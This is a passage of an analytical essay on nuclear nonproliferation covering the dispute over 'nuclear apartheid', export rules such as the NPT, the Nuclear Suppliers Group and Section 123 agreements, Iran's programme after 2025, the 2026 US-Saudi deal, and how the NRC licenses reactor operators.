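The record in South Asia has not settled the dispute. Ganguly and Hagerty, in *Fearful Symmetry*, count six crises between India and Pakistan in about two decades, all but one of which ended peacefully. The exception was the Kargil conflict, which killed at least 1,000 soldiers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Indians concluded from it that Pakistan's generals now felt free to use small-scale violence, because fear of nuclear war would hold India back. South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week* quotes a similar verdict from a book on the region, which blames the crises partly on military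 biases and organisational failings. Kargil was a war between two nuclear states, which is a problem for Waltz's argument, but it stayed conventional, as he would have predicted.

### The objection from inequality

Sagan's opponents can accept everything he says about organisations and still ask why the old nuclear states should be the ones to act on it. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, did so in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), after India's nuclear tests that May. He asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five recognised nuclear powers increase security, and why deterrence should fail in India if it works in the West. He objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state, but he used "nuclear apartheid" to mean a wider divide, which separated Africa and southern Asia from the states that nuclear weapons protect, including allies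 such as Japan and South Korea that have none of their own. He said India would accept disarmament for all or equal security for all, but not a permanent division.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in 1999 that Western experts have doubts about others that they don't apply to themselves. Inkstick's *Oriental Is for Rugs, Not for Foreign Policy* summarises the pattern he found as "we" are responsible and "they" are unstable. Liberals and conservatives share this view. Gusterson's *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006) quotes Kenneth Adelman, a senior official under Reagan, who saw the real danger in "some miserable Third World country". It also quotes Hans Bethe, a physicist revered by many for his work on disarmament, who thought "more responsible countries" needed nuclear weapons to deter such a country from using them. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds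 that an American president can condemn a North Korean missile test in the same week that the United States tests its own missile, without anyone calling it hypocrisy.

Singh and Gusterson show that the judges have been inconsistent. That doesn't make the risks equal or mean that the remedy is to give everyone access, since the judges could also follow the rules they set for others. Singh doesn't oppose every restriction. He complains at length that China passed nuclear technology to Pakistan and that nobody stopped it, so he partly wants stricter enforcement against India's rivals. He was also defending his own government. A critic in Himal Southasian rejected the apartheid argument altogether, arguing that India had become militarily more secure over the previous decade and had long considered nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

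### When a difference in risk justifies different treatment

A hospital doesn't insult a first-year medical student by keeping her out of the operating theatre. Likewise, if one state is much more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, outsiders can treat the two differently without contempt for either. This is a good reply to Singh, but it needs better evidence of the difference in risk than Adelman or Bethe offered.

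The evidence should identify a feature that raises the risk and explain how, as Sagan's point about warning time does. In the age of bombers, the superpowers had many hours to check an alarm. That fell to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and to less than ten only in the 1970s, after missile submarines arrived off their coasts. India and Pakistan started with almost no margin, as any two neighbours would have, whatever their culture. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) makes an argument specific to Pakistan. Deterrence theory assumes that violence from a state reflects what its leaders want, but militants who attack India from Pakistan may or may not be acting for the leadership. India could retaliate with conventional forces, which could trigger Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Unlike talk of the "Third World", this argument distinguishes Pakistan from India.

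The judge also has to look for the same feature in itself, and the available records make that comparison hard. Ogilvie-White (1996) warned that much of the evidence came from the older nuclear states, whose governments had been more open, and that applying it to secretive programmes had produced a distorted and ethnocentric analysis. Historians know about the rigged missiles in Montana because American records became available. If a secretive state has disclosed no similar incidents, we can't infer that it is either safe or incompetent.

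A difference in risk is also not always enough to justify excluding someone. For example, the strong user described earlier has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident each year, and another applicant might have twice that chance. The rule admits both if an accident would do 300 times as much harm as a year's access does good and neither could build the technology alone.

### Tests for a defensible restriction

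A restriction can rest on a correct assessment of the risk and still give the excluded party no reason to accept it. One requirement that would help is that the judge publish its criteria before it looks at any applicant. Otherwise it can tailor them to exclude someone it already dislikes.

The judge should then apply the criteria to everyone, including itself. The same criteria can restrict some actors and not others, but a judge that fails its own test has to restrict itself or concede that the criterion matters less than it claimed. A rule barring nuclear weapons for any state whose officers could launch them without authorization would have applied to the United States in October 1962.

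The evidence should concern the applicant, not the average for its region or income level, and the applicant should be able to see it and respond. If the judge still refuses, somebody else should hear an appeal. Appeals matter a great deal because wrongful refusals are hard to detect. An accident may eventually reveal that an applicant should not have been admitted, but a wrongly refused applicant never gets to build the record that would prove the judge wrong.

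Whoever refuses an applicant should also say what would change the decision. The conditions should be concrete, such as hiring twenty more inspectors and passing a review, because a government can't act on a demand to "become a responsible country." An applicant with a real prospect of qualifying has less reason to build its own version in the meantime.

Compensation is the requirement that judges will like least. A country refused a reactor for its neighbours' safety loses a benefit, and the neighbours could replace some of it, perhaps with cheap electricity. Having to compensate would also improve their judgement. A neighbour that bears the risk of a reactor and gets none of the power will want to refuse even a very careful operator. If it had to make up for the lost benefit, it would refuse only when the harm it expected to avoid was worth more.

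Finally, restrictions should expire unless somebody renews them. Singh objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because its members extended its 25-year term indefinitely in 1995, which in his view made the nuclear powers' privilege permanent. Review should also cover the users already admitted, since a good regulator can lose its staff or its independence.

All of this has drawbacks. Applicants can game published criteria, for instance by hiring inspectors and then ignoring them. A government might apply for a reactor it doesn't want to collect the compensation. Evidence about intent often comes from spies, and a judge that reveals it may lose the source, so some hearings would have to be closed. When the danger is large and immediate, a judge may have to refuse first and hear the appeal afterwards.

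### A judge with something to gain

These procedures work badly if the judge profits from the decision. Suppose that an accident would do 500 times as much harm as a year's access does good, and that refused applicants can't build the technology themselves. The strong user has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident, so its expected harm is half its benefit and a neutral judge admits it. A judge that competes with the applicant will refuse if keeping it out is worth more to the judge than the remaining half of the benefit. The weak user has a 2 percent chance of an accident, so its expected harm is ten times its benefit, but a vendor that would bear none of that harm will supply it for any profit.

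Singh accused the nuclear powers of passing technology to "preferred clients" as merchandise or as a reward for loyalty, and wrote that those who helped proliferation went unpunished. Judgements of a country's character can follow the same interests, since whoever judges can choose the description that suits the deal. A 2014 article by R. Das, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?*, found two descriptions of India in discussions of its nuclear relations with the United States, one as a rational partner with shared economic and political interests and the other as a potentially irresponsible non-Western country.

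Military advantage is harder to remove than profit. The recognised nuclear powers gain from every state that goes without the bomb, even when their warnings about accidents are sincere. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists Waltz's claim that the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states, and nobody is in a position to refuse those states the technology. A judge can show good faith by giving up the technology too. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* takes this approach to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), calling for treaties that would forbid governments as well as companies to build it. But this only works for a technology that the judge can do without, and a country with reactors is unlikely to close them so that it can refuse one to Belarus.

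When the party that judges who may have a technology also keeps it for itself, the next best arrangement is to separate the experts from the decision-makers. The firm that understands a process best is often the one selling it. In the laser enrichment case, GE Hitachi wrote the only informed assessment of its own proliferation risk. A regulator with no stake could have required that assessment, paid rival experts to challenge it and then made the decision itself. When AI companies don't disclose how they choose trusted partners, no outsider can review their choices in this way. Neither Lithuania nor Rosatom should be the sole judge of the Astravets plant, since Lithuania would share the fallout and gets none of the benefit, and Rosatom sold the reactors.

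## Restricting which states get nuclear technology

For a short time after 1945, the US government alone could decide who got nuclear technology, and it chose not to share it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most nuclear information secret and barred officials from sharing it even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. A few months later the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, had tested one three years earlier. Secrecy may have delayed both countries, but it also led Britain to become an independent producer instead of a partner on which Washington could have imposed conditions.

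### From international ownership to Atoms for Peace

Some American officials wanted something better than secrecy. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public-power administrator David Lilienthal, argued that inspection would be weak if every country could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, because inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for and a government could quickly change its purpose. The report therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run all enrichment and reprocessing plants, while countries did less dangerous work under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge the government's intentions.

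This plan would have withheld the dangerous steps from every country, eventually including the United States, so nobody would have had to grade countries. The difficulty was agreeing when the United States would give up its bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946, wanted the United States to do so only once the controls were working. He also added punishments for violators, which he wanted to protect from a Security Council veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and settle the controls afterwards. At the end of December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it went no further. Some blame Baruch's attack on the veto, though Stalin was already building a bomb and might well have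 refused any plan that let foreigners run Soviet mines.

In December 1953, when there was less left to keep secret, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations. Under this plan, countries would get help with civil nuclear technology in return for promising to use it peacefully. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow exports, and the IAEA opened in 1957 to promote the technology and check that countries kept their promises. The United States trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors, some with highly enriched fuel. This was close to relying on everyone's precautions, since most friendly states could have the technology if they accepted the conditions.

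India showed how weak those conditions could be. Canada supplied it with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised to use both peacefully, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. Indian engineers built their own reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and used it in a nuclear device that they exploded on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called this a peaceful explosion and denied breaking its promise. A better test of technical competence would not have prevented the explosion, because India's engineers were highly skilled.

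The main exporters responded by meeting in London to agree on common terms, so that a buyer refused by one could not go to the next. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell items on a shared list only under IAEA inspection and only to buyers that promised not to make any nuclear explosive, and to exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group also required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear material under inspection, including any they had produced themselves. The group now has 48 members, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

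### How an export works today

If an American company wants to sell a power reactor to a country without nuclear weapons, the first condition comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and all other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons. Article III requires these other members to accept IAEA safeguards and forbids suppliers to sell them nuclear material or specialised equipment without safeguards. Article IV affirms the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on those who can help others develop it to do so. In return for the others' restraint, the five nuclear powers promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, and their slow progress is one reason critics describe the arrangement as nuclear apartheid.

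The buyer also has its own agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it, and lets inspectors check those accounts against their own measurements. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter controls, inspections under this standard agreement cover only sites where nuclear material is present. That gap let Iraq and North Korea hide a good deal of nuclear activity in the early 1990s. The Additional Protocol of 1997 therefore lets inspectors visit at short notice, take environmental samples, and enter places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states have ratified one.

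Under the supplier guidelines, the seller's government has to obtain assurances about peaceful use, physical protection and resale. In 2011, the suppliers agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should also have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, suitable safeguards arranged with the IAEA.

American law then requires the two governments to sign an agreement that meets nine criteria, under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer must keep the supplied material under safeguards permanently, protect it adequately and never use it for military purposes. It needs American consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on what it received, and the United States can demand everything back if the buyer tests a bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. The president must also determine that the deal poses no unreasonable risk to American security. An agreement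 that meets all nine criteria takes effect unless both houses of Congress pass a resolution against it within 90 days of continuous session, and the president can veto that resolution. The company still needs an export licence for the reactor itself. The United States has 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

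Some buyers go further and promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at all. The United Arab Emirates did so in 2009, and American officials have since called such a pledge the "gold standard."

| Step | Main question | What it tests about operating competence |
|---|---|---|
| NPT membership | Has the state renounced the bomb? | Nothing |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Is the declared material still there? | Accurate accounts |
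| Additional Protocol | Is anything undeclared? | Very little |
| Supplier guidelines | Will the goods stay peaceful and stay put? | Guards and locks |
| Section 123 agreement | Will the buyer accept American conditions and vetoes? | Guards and locks |
| Pledge not to enrich or reprocess | Will it avoid the two sensitive steps? | Nothing |

A government could pass all of these steps without a single qualified reactor inspector. The steps cover whether the buyer wants a bomb and whether outsiders would notice if it made one. The only skills they cover are bookkeeping and preventing theft. The IAEA's readiness reviews cover a newcomer's institutions, but no step in the table depends on passing one. Restricting nuclear technology to "responsible" states has therefore mostly meant restricting it to trusted ones, and a careless ally can get a reactor more easily than a careful rival.

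### The exception for India

India had never joined the NPT, and from 1992 a Nuclear Suppliers Group rule shut it out of most nuclear trade because it had not put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India and offered in 2005 to reopen that trade. Congress made an exception for India in US law in 2006. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose founders had met because of India's 1974 test, agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule.

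In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA inspection and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It also signed an Additional Protocol, though the Arms Control Association notes that critics consider it a weak version. Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none, since India was never going to give up its weapons and had a good record of not passing the technology on. This argument is serious because by 2008 exclusion had pushed India into designing and building its own reactors and could do little more to change Indian policy.

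The opponents worried more about what other states would conclude. Eight Indian reactors stayed outside inspection, and imported fuel for the civil ones freed India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. NPT members had given up the bomb to get civil nuclear trade, which India could now have while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and the United States refused, but China went on selling it reactors, claiming that an older contract covered them. The suppliers had published no criteria that a state outside the treaty could meet, so Pakistan could not know how to qualify and could reasonably suspect that the size of India's economy had mattered more than India's behaviour.

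The damage to the rule is hard to measure. No member left the NPT over the exception, but it gave every later applicant a precedent. The commercial reward was small, and no American company has sold India a reactor since.

### Whether withholding technology prevents weapons

The policy is based on the assumption that civil nuclear help makes a bomb more likely, and three studies in the journal *International Security* give partly conflicting evidence on this. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) compared more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 with the dates when states started weapons programmes, using statistical models that accounted for military threats and industrial strength. States that received civil help were more likely to start a programme, especially if they also faced military disputes. About 80 percent of the states that started one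 had received such help first. The other four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before anyone was offering it.

Fuhrmann's explanation is that civil help trains the people a bomb project needs and makes the project look cheaper to a leader who later feels threatened. The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many states that never wanted a bomb also had civil help. A government that already wants a bomb might also ask for civil help as cover, which would produce the same pattern. Controlling for threats reduces this problem but can't remove it.

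Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It found that states with a power reactor in operation or under construction had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a state more capable of building a bomb, but argues that two political effects counteract this. The programme attracts foreign attention, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. It also makes the state depend on foreign suppliers, who can threaten to cut off their support. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors.

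The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which covered research reactors or training and never led to a power station. Miller counts power programmes, which involve expensive plants that need foreign fuel and parts. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so its case fits Fuhrmann's findings without contradicting Miller's. The studies also disagree about how help affects a state's political choices. Fuhrmann argues that it mainly tempts states to seek a bomb, while Miller argues that it also makes them dependent on their suppliers. So few states have ever sought a bomb that neither study can settle this, and Miller's failure to find a significant effect does not rule out a moderate one.

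R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) challenges an assumption behind export controls, that states can make little progress without outside help. It traces the development of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, in twenty countries. Many of them built working machines largely by themselves, using small teams and equipment that many developing countries now have. The basic design dates back to at least the late 1950s, when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt one at the University of Virginia. Kemp concludes that controls on technology cannot stop a determined state, and that policy should focus on whether states want the bomb.

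If Kemp is right, then q, the chance in the earlier single-applicant rule that a refused state builds its own version, is high for centrifuges, at least among states determined to have them. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann, because help shouldn't matter much if states can manage without it. It also weakens Miller's point about detection, since a small centrifuge plant made from local parts could escape the notice that a power programme attracts. Libya is a counterexample to Kemp. It bought centrifuge parts and designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but lacked the organisation and skill to get an enrichment plant working, and gave the project up in 2003.

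The studies support selling reactors more readily than enrichment plants. A supplier has some influence over a buyer whose reactor depends on foreign fuel, but that dependence ends once the buyer can make its own. The studies also suggest that refusing to sell a state an enrichment plant gives suppliers time, which they need to use to change what the state wants.

### A fuel bank for states that don't enrich

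A country that gives up enrichment depends on others for fuel, and they might cut it off over a dispute unrelated to weapons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million for an international reserve of low-enriched uranium if governments would also contribute. Donors gave about $150 million in all. The IAEA owns the reserve and keeps it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The storage site opened in 2017 and received the uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one large reactor and run it for about three years.

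A state can buy from the bank if its normal supply has failed for political rather than commercial or technical reasons and nobody else will sell to it. It must have a full safeguards agreement, have no unresolved safeguards problems before the IAEA's board, and pay the market price. It does not have to renounce enrichment. Many developing countries had opposed that condition because they saw the bank as a way to take away their rights under Article IV.

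So far no state appears to have drawn on the bank. The ordinary fuel market has worked well enough, so this isn't a sign of failure, and the reserve may have reassured some governments about relying on that market. But there's little sign that it has persuaded any government to give up plans to enrich. Its stock is small compared with the needs of a country with a dozen reactors, and it offers nothing to a government that wants its own industry or the ability to make a bomb later. It is also closed to states under investigation, which are the hardest case.

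### Iran after the inspectors left

Iran belongs to the NPT and has always cited the treaty's Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy. Western suppliers refused to sell it an enrichment plant, so it bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network and then learned to make centrifuges itself. A 2015 agreement capped its enrichment at 3.67 percent. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched far beyond the cap. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

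Uranium enriched to 60 percent is much closer to a weapon than it sounds. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work. They assign uranium with a concentration x of uranium-235 the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The work is the value of the product plus that of the waste, minus that of the natural uranium fed in, with each value multiplied by mass. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, enriching to each level takes the following share of the work needed to reach 90 percent, per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product.

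| Enriched to | Typical use | Share of the work to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power reactors | 67% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's stockpile | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

The early steps of enrichment take most of the effort because they remove so much uranium-238. Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as roughly enough for one bomb.

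On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of the month, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Israel and the United States began a longer war on 28 February 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*.

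The bombing destroyed or badly damaged enrichment plants, but outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the program. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a further plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors enter. In November 2026 the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though that doesn't prove Iran has diverted any. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for about 18 months, but that he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to rebuild the damaged plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could return to the bombed sites only after the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

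Grossi's agency still received information about one declared site, the power station at Bushehr, which Russia built and supplies with fuel. The inspectors know almost nothing about the enrichment plants, which Iran developed largely on its own. This fits Miller's argument that foreign supply makes nuclear programs more visible, although Bushehr is also the site Iran has least reason to hide.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Two months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The United States had bombed some of the sites it wanted inspected, and the other three governments are its allies. Iran can use this as an excuse for blocking inspections, and other states may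 sincerely wonder whether declaring a nuclear site only helps an enemy target it.

### The review conference of 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

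Negotiators repeatedly weakened the draft but still could not reach agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the first version mentioned Iran's non-compliance, while the last stated only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and that sentence was still in dispute. Negotiators had also removed a statement of concern about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace their expired treaty on long-range weapons. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, while Jiji Press points to disagreements about disarmament. The two causes are related because states without nuclear weapons are less willing to condemn another such state while the nuclear powers neglect their disarmament obligations.

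The failure changed no one's legal duties. The treaty still has 191 members, who must still accept inspections. But tightening the common rules would need broad agreement among them, and for now they can't even agree on how to describe the most obvious breach, which leaves more of the decisions to individual suppliers.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States signed a Section 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia after more than a decade of talks. The talks had stalled because Saudi Arabia refused US demands to adopt the Additional Protocol and to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. Marco Rubio, who defended the agreement as secretary of state, had sponsored a Senate bill that would have made both compulsory.

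Under the agreement, the two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment would make sense. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could have enrichment to 5 percent, and after a further study to 20 percent. One option is a "black box", a plant on Saudi soil that Americans would build and run without showing the Saudis how the machines work. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. According to the table above, even enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the security of the arrangement would depend on who controlled the plant, which Saudi Arabia could try to seize if the two countries fell out.

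In place of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA will carry out extra inspections at sites covered by the agreement, usually with 24 hours' notice. Saudi Arabia could run other sites, such as uranium mines, outside those rules. The Arms Control Association, where Davenport directs nonproliferation policy, argues that these inspections will catch the diversion of American-supplied material but may miss a secret programme, which is the weakness the Additional Protocol was meant to fix. Grossi considers the inspection terms satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). His opinion deserves weight because his inspectors will do the work, but the IAEA is shut out of most of Iran's programme and may also be glad of any extra access.

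Saudi Arabia's intentions are unusually clear. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country did not want a bomb but would quickly get one if Iran got one. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment from September 2026, which found that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The kingdom has no known weapons programme and cannot yet make bomb material. But under a rule that tests intent, a conditional promise to build a bomb should count as a serious warning, particularly when nobody can verify whether Iran is meeting the condition.

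Rubio defends the deal by saying that Saudi Arabia could have gone elsewhere. "We're not the only show in town," he said, according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. Before the governments had published the terms, Toohill argued similarly in *What The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for the American Nuclear Industry* that an American agreement would bring more scrutiny than one with another supplier. The argument is plausible for reactors, because Saudi Arabia has already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

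The argument that other countries will sell if the United States doesn't is much weaker for enrichment, where there is less evidence that they want to. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia's Rosatom likes to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, so it would lose business if its customers made their own. If the United States ignores the 2011 guideline on enrichment, it gives other suppliers a reason to ignore it too, so acting on Rubio's claim about competition could make it true.

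Other states are likely to ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia. The UAE's agreement lets it reopen talks if a neighbour gets a better deal, so it may drop its pledge not to enrich, the best-known pledge of this kind. Senator Edward Markey, who opposes the Saudi agreement, expects Iran, Egypt and Turkey to insist on equal treatment, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). He has an interest in predicting the worst, but Iran has long refused limits that its neighbours don't accept, and American negotiators are asking it to stop enriching for 15 to 20 years while they study enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

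At the start of December 2026 the Senate had not yet voted, and Congress had until the middle of the month to object. Few people expected it to block the agreement. If it doesn't, the agreement will still take effect only after the two governments exchange letters, and President Trump has said that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and recognising Israel would not show whether Saudi Arabia could run a reactor safely or would refrain from seeking nuclear weapons.

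## Testing whether a reactor operator is competent

Export controls reveal little about whether a buyer can run a reactor safely. The regulator in the plant's host country is mainly responsible for judging that. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has one of the most detailed procedures for doing so.

### How the United States qualifies an operator

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC demand the information it needs to judge an applicant's "technical and financial qualifications" (quoted in NRC, 2004). Before the commission lets a plant run, eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* requires it to find that the builder has substantially finished the plant as its permit describes. The commission must also find that the company is technically and financially qualified, and that there is reasonable assurance the company can run the plant without endangering the public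 and will follow the rules.

For the technical finding, the applicant describes its organisation, including who is responsible for what, which qualifications each post requires, and how it will train staff and handle an emergency. For the financial finding, it must show that it has the money to build and run the plant, or reasonable assurance of getting it. A company short of money may put off repairs. Electric utilities are exempt from the financial test because the NRC presumes they can recover their costs from customers.

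Each person who works the controls also needs a licence. Under the NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the employer must certify that it needs another operator and that the candidate has finished its training. The candidate must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room. The candidate then has a medical check, followed by a written examination and an operating test. Someone who fails can reapply two months after the first refusal, six months after the second, and two years after each later one.

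The company may draft the examinations, but the commission approves them, and its own examiners run and grade the simulator and walk-through tests (NRC, 1998). This oversight matters because an employer with a vacancy has a reason to pass a weak candidate. To stay qualified, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to 24 months (rule text on FindLaw). They also need a medical examination every two years and must report a felony conviction within 30 days (eCFR).

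The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence or the plant's. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and that managers had tolerated it. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. The sleeping operators had passed their examinations, which tested their knowledge and skills while an examiner watched. The NRC did not learn how they behaved on an ordinary night until the plant had been running for years.

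### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and license reactors faster. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules, but many are late. The table uses the schedule in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), dated 1 September.

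| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, an optional new route to a reactor licence | Final, March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, in force since May 2026 |
| Part 57, a fast route for microreactors | Proposed May 2026, final rule due January 2027 |
| Rewrite of reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed July 2026, final rule due February 2027 |
| Changes to financial tests and control-room licensing | Proposed September 2026, final rule due March 2027 |

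Part 53 weakens the financial test. An applicant need only "appear" financially qualified, a standard that K&L Gates expects to be easier to meet than the older one (*Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The applicant must still submit cost estimates and a financial plan. According to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, an applicant that has half the construction money or less when it applies should propose licence conditions that let the NRC check that it has the rest before construction starts. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would bring the financial test for other reactor licences into line with Part 53 and make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

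Part 53 also lets an applicant set the number of licensed operators by analysing its own design instead of following a fixed table. At plants designed to get through an accident without human help, the company can train and test its operators under a general licence, so the NRC no longer examines each of them. Part 57 would move the assessment further from the operators to the reactor. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor would qualify if it held no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and an accident would give someone at the site boundary no more than 1 rem, about the dose an American receives from all sources in one or two years. Limiting the harm an accident can do is a sensible answer to doubts about the operator, if the accident analysis is right.

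The NRC has also already made two changes to the operators' examinations, neither of which looks alarming. It folded a separate test of basic reactor theory into each plant's own written examination, and it now grades mistakes in the operating test more closely by how much they matter for safety, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

The cuts to inspection are more serious. In 2026 the commission approved changes that cut safety inspection resources for existing large reactors by about 38 percent and security inspection resources by 50 percent, according to the American law firm Morgan Lewis. The NRC (2026) says the changes match the intensity of oversight to the industry's safety performance, which has been good for a long time. But part of the evidence for that performance comes from the inspections, and a problem like the one at Peach Bottom does not appear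 in an application.

The executive order also limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who review the NRC's safety judgements, to the minimum work the law requires. The NRC finalised a rule on the committee's role in November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, wants faster licensing but warns against damaging public confidence in the NRC's independence. Nobody can yet tell from the accident record whether the reforms have made reactors less safe.

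### How the IAEA assesses newcomers

A country without reactors usually lacks both an experienced operator and a regulator able to judge one. The IAEA's Milestones approach, first published in 2007, is a guide to building both. It has three phases, each ending in a milestone:

- The government studies what nuclear power would require, until it can make an informed commitment.
- It drafts laws, sets up a regulator and prepares a site, until it is ready to order a plant.
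- It builds the plant and trains the people, until the operator is ready to start it.

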